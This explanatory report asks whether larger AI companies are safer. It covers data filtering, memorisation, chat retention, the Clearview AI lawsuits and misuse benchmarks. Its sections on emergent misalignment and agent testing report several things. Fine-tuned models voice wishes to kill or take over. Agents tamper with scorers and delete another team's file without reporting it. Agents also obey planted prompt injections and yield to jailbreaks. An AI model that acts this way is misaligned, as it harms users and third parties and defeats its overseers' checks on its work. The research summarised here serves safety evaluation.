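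Filtering is also much less reliable at changing a model's behaviour than at limiting its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic text before training. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on the toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove a scientific fact because it appears in only a few documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request. It may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If they are right, removing all unpleasant text could make a model less safe.

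### A few thousand bad examples

A very small amount of data can change a model's behaviour if it comes late in training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In some answers it expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The 6,000 examples probably came to no more than a few million tokens, while a large model is trained on trillions.

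The effect is less common than the most striking figure suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked for their interesting answers after seeing the results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using about 6,000 examples for each. The same number of examples of good advice had no such effect, so the bad content caused it, rather than the amount of fine-tuning. When they mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000, the model began to misbehave when 25% of the health advice was bad, but for code it took 75%. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment.

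Good examples therefore offset bad ones here, although extra clean text did little to offset planted documents. A likely reason is that good advice directly contradicts bad advice, whereas planted documents affect a model's behavior in rare circumstances that clean text never covers. Variety doesn't seem to help, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in one model, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics strengthened its effect.

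Schreiber and Goldstein tried to replicate the original result and found that it depends heavily on the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. They trained each of the other models twice, from different random starting points, and the table shows the results.

| Model | Parameters | Clear misalignment |
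|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | Both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | Both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | One run |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | One run |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | One run |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | Neither run |

Larger models were more susceptible. Across 13 models, the correlation between the number of parameters and the strength of the effect was 0.67, which is statistically significant. All the open-weight models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the amount of fine-tuning data can't explain the difference. The amount of original training text might explain it, since larger models are usually trained on more text, but this study can't separate that effect from the effect of model size.

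But smaller models can also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues cite another team that used different data and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time from a model with only 14 billion parameters. By 2026, researchers had reported the effect with many kinds of data, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets reported to cause it.

The way developers train a model can matter as much as the examples they use. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models mostly learned to write insecure code before their behaviour in other areas got worse. In five of the seven runs with clear misalignment, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the prompts in the training examples, but not their content, weakened the effect by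 52.5% on average.

The original training text may still play a part. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that become stronger in misaligned models. They searched a million web documents for text that produces the same patterns and found many stories about villains and domination. Bad examples may therefore bring out characters that a model already learned from the web. But any large collection of web text contains stories about villains, so another trillion tokens might make little difference.

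### How much text a model can store

Large datasets also raise privacy concerns, because a model sometimes memorises passages and can repeat them to anyone. A larger dataset contains more passages that someone would prefer to keep private, but a model can memorise only a limited amount of text.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The amount of stored information rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that gives

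$$8 \text{ billion} \times 3.6 \approx 29 \text{ billion bits}$$

Dividing this by the number of training tokens gives the most the model could store per token, on average:

| Training tokens | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| 160 billion | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.029 |
| 15 trillion | 0.002 |

By comparison, each token in the random sequences contained 11 bits of information. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it takes fewer bits to store, but still far more than 0.002 per token. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can't come close to storing them all.

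The exact limit is uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a different test and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. But in both studies, the amount a model could store grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

More training text can therefore reduce how much a model memorises of the average passage. If the model stays the same size, its storage has to cover more tokens. If the developer has a fixed amount of compute, which limits the product of parameters and tokens, more text also means a smaller model with less storage. If the developer instead increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion, the storage per token doesn't change. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is 0.18 bits.

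A low average doesn't protect every passage, because models don't store text evenly. Suppose a 100-token passage takes 300 bits to store. A model with 29 billion bits would have room for about 96 million such passages if it stored nothing else. They would make up less than 0.1% of 15 trillion tokens, but could still include a lot of private information. Models can also store long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering four nearly complete books from the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

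Models are most likely to memorise passages that are repeated in their training data. Each time a passage comes up, training adjusts the model's parameters to predict it a little better, and many adjustments can add up to an exact copy. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that memorisation rises faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorise passages with few copies. It cites a study in which removing duplicates reduced memorised output about tenfold. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a passage.

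Models can also memorise rare passages because general patterns don't help to predict them. A model that has learned English can guess most of "thank you for your email" without remembering any particular message, but it can only predict someone's phone number well by storing it. It will usually forget a number that appears once, but can learn one that appears on hundreds of pages.

The number of duplicates can therefore matter more for privacy than the total volume. Birhane and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 30% of the images and captions in the larger LAION dataset were duplicates. Removing them would shrink the dataset and reduce how much a model memorised, but adding the same amount of new text without removing any duplicates would not give the same protection.

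### What developers disclose

Outsiders often can't compare companies by data volume, because most developers don't disclose what they trained their models on. Even a published token count wouldn't show how many tokens were duplicates, what data the developer had removed, or which examples the model was trained on last.

Developers rarely give details of how they filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies said they had removed harmful text before training, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

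This secrecy can make open developers look worse than closed ones. Birhane and colleagues could count hateful captions in LAION's datasets because anyone could download them. They couldn't do the same for the private datasets behind Google's and OpenAI's image models, which may have contained more hateful text or less.

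## Does holding more personal data make a company riskier?

A company that holds personal data on more people can harm more people if something goes wrong. But how likely that is, and how much each person would suffer, depends mainly on the kind of data, how long the company keeps it and who can access it.

### How stored data causes harm

Breaches are the most familiar danger, and some result from carelessness rather than skilled hacking. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* reports that ClarityCheck, a reverse image search and identity verification service, left a misconfigured database open to outsiders. The same mistake would have exposed a smaller database too, but the damage from a leak depends on how many people the data covers and how sensitive it is. Face images are sensitive because people can't change their faces as they can a stolen password.

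People with permission to use a database can also abuse it. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026) lists reports from three US police departments whose officers used databases from Flock, a supplier of licence-plate cameras, for unauthorised searches or personal tracking. An officer who wants to follow one person needs only that person's records, so this risk depends little on the total volume of data and more on who can run searches and whether anyone checks them afterwards.

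When a company sells or shares data, its controls no longer protect the copy, so the risk depends on who receives the data and what they may do with it. Product features can also be designed to share data. OpenAI once let search engines index chats that users had shared with other people, and removed the feature after complaints.

For government demands, retention time matters most, because a company can't hand over a chat it has already deleted. If it kept the chat for five years without needing to, it may have to hand it over.

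Deleting stored data doesn't help much once a company has trained a model on it, because the model may have memorised parts of it. The US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both the personal information they used to train AI systems and the algorithms. A company can reduce the risk from memorisation by removing names and numbers from the data before training.

Data volume matters most for profiling, where the risk depends on how much data a company holds about each person. One location record might show that someone visited a hospital, while a year of records could show where they live and work, whom they visit and roughly what illness they have. Profiling can also do harm when it misidentifies someone. Crow's Nest reports that a federal judge in Kentucky refused immunity to a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely because of an AI face match.

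### What chatbot companies keep

Chats can be more revealing than most other records because people explain their problems in their own words. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University read 28 privacy policies and related documents to examine what the six members of the Frontier Model Forum do with users' chats. The table shows the policies as of May 2025, updated for a change Anthropic made that September.

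| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default | How long it keeps chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, judging by a notice in its chatbot | Some or all indefinitely | The study gives conflicting information |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Five years, or 30 days if the user opts out of training | Doesn't allow them |
| Google | Yes | 18 months by default, or three years if a person has reviewed the chat | Trains on chats from ages 13–18 only if they opt in |
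| Meta | Yes | Some or all indefinitely | Allows them from 13 and probably trains on their chats |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not indefinitely | Allows them but doesn't train on their chats if they are signed in |
| OpenAI | Yes | Some or all indefinitely | Allows them from 13 and probably trains on their chats |

Even companies that limit how long they store chats appear to keep some indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Age limits may not work well either, since Anthropic didn't require users to prove their age to open an account.

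How long a company keeps data greatly affects how much it holds. Suppose a service receives a million chats a day. If it deletes each one after 30 days, it holds 30 million at a time. If it keeps them for five years, it eventually holds about 1.8 billion, around 60 times as many, with no new customers. Anthropic uses both periods, depending on the user's choice about training, so that choice also affects how much a hacker or a court could obtain.

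The differences among the six companies don't follow their size. Anthropic, the least valuable of them at the time, had the strictest rule on training until it dropped that rule, and it still has the strictest rule on children. Outside the six, King and colleagues note that Apple doesn't train its AI systems on user data and that Proton, a much smaller company, keeps no logs of chats.

Companies also typically exclude their business customers' chats from training by default, whereas their consumer users have to opt out, if they can. As with transparency, whether a company trains on chats seems to depend more on the type of customer than on the size of the company.

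Large companies can combine data from several products, which gives them one advantage in profiling over a start-up that has only a chatbot. Microsoft says in its policy that it trains AI on data from its search engine, its news site and people's interactions with its ads. Meta uses posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not private messages.

Workers' access to chats is another problem. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats. Of the six companies, only Microsoft said it tries to remove specific personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training on them. The others may do so without mentioning it in these documents.

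A later study found much the same defaults. Every major provider now trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Google users who opt out by turning off the "Keep Activity" setting generally lose their saved chats, which makes it hard to return to a long piece of work.

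### Clearview AI

Clearview AI shows how much personal data a small company can hold. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded it in 2017 to build a search engine for faces. The company copies photos from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger, and Clearview returns other photos of that person with links to the pages they came from. Those pages can reveal the person's name, friends, politics and religion.

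Clearview's database had 3 billion images by early 2020 and about 10 billion by October 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. By October 2025 Clearview said it had more than 60 billion (Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). But the company was worth only about $225 million in January 2024. About a year later it was still unprofitable, with annual recurring revenue of $16 million (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*), an amount Anthropic now earns in about two hours.

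Clearview initially controlled access loosely. Its customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's, and it gave free trial accounts to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge. The people who sued Clearview say it also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data, such as face measurements. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to end the free trials and to stop giving private parties access unless they complied with that law (ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*). Since then, its US customers have been government agencies and their contractors. The database grew to several times its earlier size, but fewer kinds of customer could search it,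 so Clearview became less open to some forms of misuse.

Government use has grown too. Police had run 2 million Clearview searches by 2024, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. In September 2025, an investigative branch of ICE, the US immigration agency, signed a $9.2 million contract (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*), and the US border agency signed its own in February 2026. In Ukraine, 18 government agencies have used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers.

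The district court noted that the database had helped to solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused. But the same search can identify someone at a protest, and the company has tried to connect faces to more information. It once tried to buy Social Security numbers and police mugshots, but the deal collapsed (404 Media, *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*). In September 2026 it was testing a tool that adds possible addresses, employers and associates to a face match (Lacsina, *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*).

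Fines have had little visible effect on Clearview. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined the company nearly €100 million in total, about seven times its annual recurring revenue in early 2025. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview hasn't paid and has ignored the regulators' decisions, since it has no office in the European Union. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could expose Clearview's executives to personal liability.

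The UK regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no power to do so, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview appealed to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case in October 2026. The company argues that its technology doesn't monitor people's behaviour and that work for foreign governments falls outside UK law. It also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). Such an order may deter a company with little money and a lot of data more than a fine it can't or won't pay.

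In Canada, Alberta's Court of Appeal also ruled against Clearview in December 2026, finding that the company had broken the province's privacy law, after similar decisions in Quebec and British Columbia earlier that year (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*).

The main US lawsuit against Clearview is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Illinois law allows damages of $1,000 per person for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. At the lower figure, damages for 225,000 of Illinois's more than 12 million residents would equal Clearview's entire estimated value. A retired judge who mediated the talks said that Clearview couldn't pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

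The lawyers therefore agreed on a settlement that would give the people in the database the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, instead of cash, if the company was sold or listed on a stock market. The stake was worth about $52 million in January 2024. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could demand 17% of Clearview's revenue over a set period. Two objectors complained that the victims would profit from the growth of the practice they had sued to stop.

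In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the district court's approval of the settlement, but for a different reason. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, wrote that the deal gave Illinois residents ten shares each, residents of three other states five each, and everyone else one, although nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people receiving one share. The case has gone back to the district court.

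Larger companies have settled similar claims without much difficulty. Facebook paid $650 million, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million. Facebook's payment was less than 0.1% of the company's value at the time, while Clearview offered 23% of its value. These settlements show that victims of a large company have a better chance of being paid, but the amounts don't measure how much harm each company did, because the cases involved different numbers of people and different conduct.

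### Are large companies breached more often?

Clearview's size didn't limit what data it could collect, but size may still affect which companies get hacked. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya et al., 2018) examines successful attacks on US listed companies. Larger, better-known and more highly valued companies were more likely to suffer one, as were companies whose boards paid less attention to managing risk.

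This doesn't mean that large companies have weaker protection. The number of successful attacks depends on how often criminals try and on how often they get through. Suppose a large company faces 100 serious attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of success, while a small company faces five attempts and each has a 10% chance:

| Company | Attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one breach |
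|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| Small | 5 | 10% | 41% |

The large company is more likely to suffer a breach even though each attempt against it is ten times less likely to succeed. The last column matters most to customers. The third column is the right measure of how well a company protects data, but outsiders rarely know that figure because companies don't publish how many attacks they stop.

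A study of listed companies also leaves out start-ups, and it can count only attacks that became public. A large company is more likely to notice a breach, and journalists are more likely to report it. The finding on boards may be more useful than the finding on size, since it suggests that similarly visible companies can differ in risk because of how they are run.

### The safety cost of keeping no records

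Deleting all user data immediately would protect users' privacy, but it would also make misuse harder to detect. Someone planning a fraud can split the work into requests that each look harmless, such as a polite email in a bank's style, a list of common surnames and a script for sending messages. The company can see the pattern only if it can connect the requests. Stored records also help it find the same person's other accounts, and some AI companies rely on these records for the misuse reports they publish.

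King and colleagues recommend open-weight models for privacy because users' data never has to leave their own machines, but keeping the data there also hides any misuse from the developer. The problem is milder for a chatbot service that keeps no logs, which can still refuse a harmful request when it arrives but can't review past conversations after the police report a crime.

But a company can investigate misuse without keeping every chat for years. Suppose an automatic filter flags one chat in a thousand at the service with a million chats a day. If the company keeps flagged chats for five years and deletes the rest after 30 days, it holds about 32 million chats instead of 1.8 billion, or 98% fewer. It would lose some evidence, because the filter would miss chats that only looked suspicious later. The flagged chats would also be unusually sensitive, and some would belong to innocent people,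 such as a novelist researching a murder, so the company would need to limit which staff could read them.

A company can also keep chats for safety without training on them. It could store them separately, let only investigators search them, and log each search. Safety justifies keeping some records, but it is a weak argument for keeping ordinary chats for a long time by default.

### What volume adds

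If a company's only risk were a breach, its expected harm in a year would be roughly

$$\text{chance of a breach} \times \text{number of people affected} \times \text{harm per person}$$

Suppose one company holds 100 million people's email addresses, a leak would cost each person $1, and the chance of a leak is 2% a year. Its expected harm is $2 million a year. Suppose another company holds one million people's conversations about their health, a leak would cost each person $500, and the chance of a leak is 5% a year. Its expected harm is $25 million a year, even though it has data on a hundredth as many people.

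When two companies hold the same kind of data and protect it equally well, the amount of data each holds still matters to a regulator who wants to prevent as much harm as possible. It matters much less to someone deciding which company to trust, because their own risk is the same at both.

The calculation understates the effect of volume in two situations. A famous store of data may attract more attacks, making a breach more likely, and more data about each person makes a breach more harmful. The number of records can be a misleading measure in both cases. Clearview's 60 billion images amount to more than seven for every person alive, so many of its newer images probably show people who were already in the database. A person's first image makes them searchable, but a later one may add only a place they visited or a friend.

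A larger database does not necessarily do more harm. US government databases hold about 1.2 billion face images, a fiftieth of Clearview's total, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Immigration agents search them from a phone app while detaining people, so someone could lose their freedom within minutes because of a wrong match.

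## Do larger companies' models resist misuse better?

Stored chats help a company notice misuse, but a well-protected model should refuse most harmful requests when they arrive. Researchers can test this by sending a model such requests and counting how often it complies. Unlike company scorecards, these tests don't depend on what a developer publishes about itself. If large companies spend more on safeguards and spend it effectively, their models should comply less often than smaller companies' models.

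### Harmful requests

In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Because real conversations usually last longer than one question, the researchers had another model play a user who tried to draw out sexual content, misinformation or violent content over five to seven exchanges. The simulated users had 32 different personalities, and the tested models acted as a general chatbot, a financial specialist or a medical specialist. Each model received 900 opening questions, for a total of 6,300 conversations.

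Among the seven models tested, larger ones were no safer than smaller ones, and GPT-4o, the largest, didn't stand out. The developer mattered more. Meta's Llama 2 models gave harmful answers significantly less often than Mistral's models or Microsoft's Phi-3. Mistral's and Microsoft's models both did badly, even though Microsoft was worth hundreds of times as much as Mistral. Jindal and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, attribute the differences to how much each developer prioritises safety. However, the Llama 2 models also refused to engage more often than the others, which makes a model less useful.

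*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) later covered more developers. It tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 with 250 prompts each, across ten areas including self-harm, illegal activities and privacy. An automated judge marked each answer safe or unsafe, and it agreed with a human rater 93% of the time. The average safety score ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R.

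The table compares each developer's best model with its approximate rank by valuation at the time. It leaves out DeepSeek, which scored 64.9% but had no clear market valuation.

| Developer | Rank by valuation | Best model | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 | Nova Premier | 85.6% |
| Google | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% |
| Meta | 3 | Llama 4 Maverick | 67.4% |
| OpenAI | 4 | GPT-4.1 | 85.5% |
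| xAI | 5 | Grok 3 | 68.7% |
| Anthropic | 6 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% |
| Mistral | 7 | Mistral Small | 70.3% |
| Cohere | 8 | Command R+ | Under 65% |
| AI21 Labs | 9 | Jamba 1.5 Mini | 65.0% |

Richer companies' models tended to be safer (rank correlation 0.55), but with nine companies the correlation would have to reach 0.70 to be statistically significant. Meta weakens the pattern more than any other company except Anthropic. Its Llama 2 models did best in the test by Jindal and colleagues, while Llama 4 placed Meta seventh of the nine developers here. The two tests differ too much to compare the scores directly, but Meta clearly lost its lead over its rivals despite its wealth.

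Model size again made little difference. Eight developers had more than one model in the test. The largest model scored highest at four of them, and a smaller one did at the other four.

The differences between models are less certain than a 34-point gap suggests. Contreras found that the 20 models differed overall (p = 0.04), but none of the 190 pairs differed significantly after he corrected for multiple comparisons. He attributes this to having only ten scores per model. His method also makes real differences hard to detect, because it treats the ten areas as repeated measurements of the same thing. Models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, and this variation between areas hides much of the difference between models. Comparing two models area by area would remove that variation.

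Much of the gap also has little to do with crime. The average score was 91.8% in the category covering fraud, scams and phishing, and eight models had perfect scores. Scores varied far more on sexually explicit content and on whether a model added a disclaimer to professional advice. A model would lose points if its company reasonably decided to let adults read erotic fiction.

### Cheating on tasks

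Newer tests also examine agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat when nobody has asked them to. For example, an agent might tamper with the program that scores its work or do something it has no permission to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

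Each model faced 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times. The table combines results from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
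| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both are Google models. A prediction based only on the company's valuation would have been the same for both. Cheating rates among Anthropic's models also differed by a factor of more than three. The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, more often than the leading closed models but less often than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

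Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance can't explain the gap between the two Google models. The UK's AI Security Institute also measures cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor model may miss some cases.

A low cheating rate makes an agent more reliable, but doesn't show that it would be hard for criminals to misuse. Cheating is a fault in the model's own conduct, whereas misuse starts with a person who wants to do harm. An agent that never cheats might still work diligently for a fraudster, and frequent cheating doesn't rule out refusing to help him.

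The order changes in a test that does involve an attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page, hoping another person's agent will read and obey them. Gray Swan measured the chance that at least one of 15 such attacks would succeed. InternetUA reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.7%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, but it makes most of its money from chips, so its valuation is a poor guide to how much work it puts into protecting a model it gives away.

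No developer has solved the problem. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model failed to resist some of them (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American testing institutes.

Gray Swan isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* mentions, and OpenAI's models have the lowest cheating rates. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers. But it pays for the public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and publishes its data so others can check the results.

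### What decides whether misuse succeeds

Gray Swan's tests of safeguards come closer to measuring misuse. They track how often a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, gets the model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical: success per attempt | Biological: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
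| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A determined person won't stop after one attempt, so the outcome depends on how many attempts they can make before the company notices and closes the account. The next table uses the chemical rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon to show the chance of at least one success, assuming each attempt is equally likely to succeed.

| Attempts before the account closes | At 1.4% per attempt | At 5.7% per attempt |
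|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 7% | 25% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |

An attacker would be slightly less likely to succeed against the weaker model at a company that closes accounts after one attempt (5.7%) than against the stronger model at a company that allows five attempts (7%). Monitoring can therefore make up for weaker refusals. But attackers learn from each failure, so later attempts probably succeed more often than calculated here.

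Closing an account for misuse achieves little if the user can open another with just a new email address. Someone with ten addresses gets ten times as many attempts. To make this harder, a company can ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity, though people can bypass all of these checks by using stolen accounts. It can also reserve its models' most dangerous abilities for customers it has vetted, such as security firms.

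The attacker's skill also matters. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. Only 2.8% of attempts succeeded, and about three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate was lowest against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest against Nvidia's Nemotron, at 11.4%. Safeguards like these would stop most casual users, but a company also has to worry about the minority who are skilled at breaking them.

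A developer's safeguards can change within days. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions that shared the same underlying model but had different protections. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the separate programs that screen for dangerous biology rarely refused a set of harmful requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused all of them. The versions with full protections had refused them throughout, so the public would probably have been protected without the fix, but only because of the screening programs.

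eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a developer's screening programs and account checks matter less once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. But weak safeguards are less dangerous if the model can't do the task. British and American government testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Its safeguards didn't prevent this kind of work, and CAISI, the US testing centre, found it better at the tasks than any open-weight model available in June 2026. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the strongest closed models managed this on 20 of the tasks on average with their safeguards switched off, though they usually refuse such work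 when the safeguards are on.

Price also affects which model people choose to misuse, especially for simple tasks that almost any model can do, such as writing fraudulent emails. For harder tasks, a model with a low price per word can still be expensive to use, since a weaker model may need many more attempts.

Money helps a company hire investigators, build screening programs and pay outsiders to attack its models before criminals do. But releasing a model's weights costs almost nothing and can undo most of these safeguards.

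### DeepSeek, Z.ai and their American rivals

The most quoted comparison of safeguards by developer comes from CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, using 19 benchmarks for capability, security and other qualities. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

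Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the leading American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

This may suggest that small companies have weaker safeguards, since DeepSeek had far fewer staff and far less revenue than OpenAI, but the developers also differ in country, in the laws they face and in how they release their models. Open weights are probably not the whole explanation, because the American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Separating the effect of size from that of priorities is harder, because one small developer can't represent all small developers.

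The evaluation's political context is also a reason for some caution. The US government tasked CAISI with assessing "adversary" AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This context may have influenced which results got the most attention, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

CAISI's later work gives a more mixed picture. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro focused on capability and put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the safeguards of another Chinese open-weight model:

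| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | Refused most, even with a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that involved developing an attack, without openly malicious wording | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more than American models, but less than other Chinese models |
| 31 publicly known methods of hijacking agents | None succeeded |
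| Hijacking attempts that adapted to the model | Resisted better than other open-weight models, but worse than closed American ones |

CAISI also found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past its refusals might not learn much.

Z.ai is small for the industry, with revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet on these tests its model seems to have been much better protected than DeepSeek's had been nine months earlier. Valuation is a confusing guide to a company's safeguards, because a higher share price doesn't in itself improve them. Z.ai's valuation rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

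CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so its tests excluded any filters Z.ai uses in its own service, while the closed American models had their usual filters on. That is slightly unfair to Z.ai, but it is the right comparison for someone worried about misuse, because a criminal can run GLM-5.2 the same way. Criminals can also remove its trained refusals, so CAISI considers its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

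A small developer can also choose to delay a release. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights at first because of the cybersecurity risk. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still warned that open-weight models with such cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument because open-weight models compete with its own, but the AI Security Institute has also urged defenders to prepare for such models.

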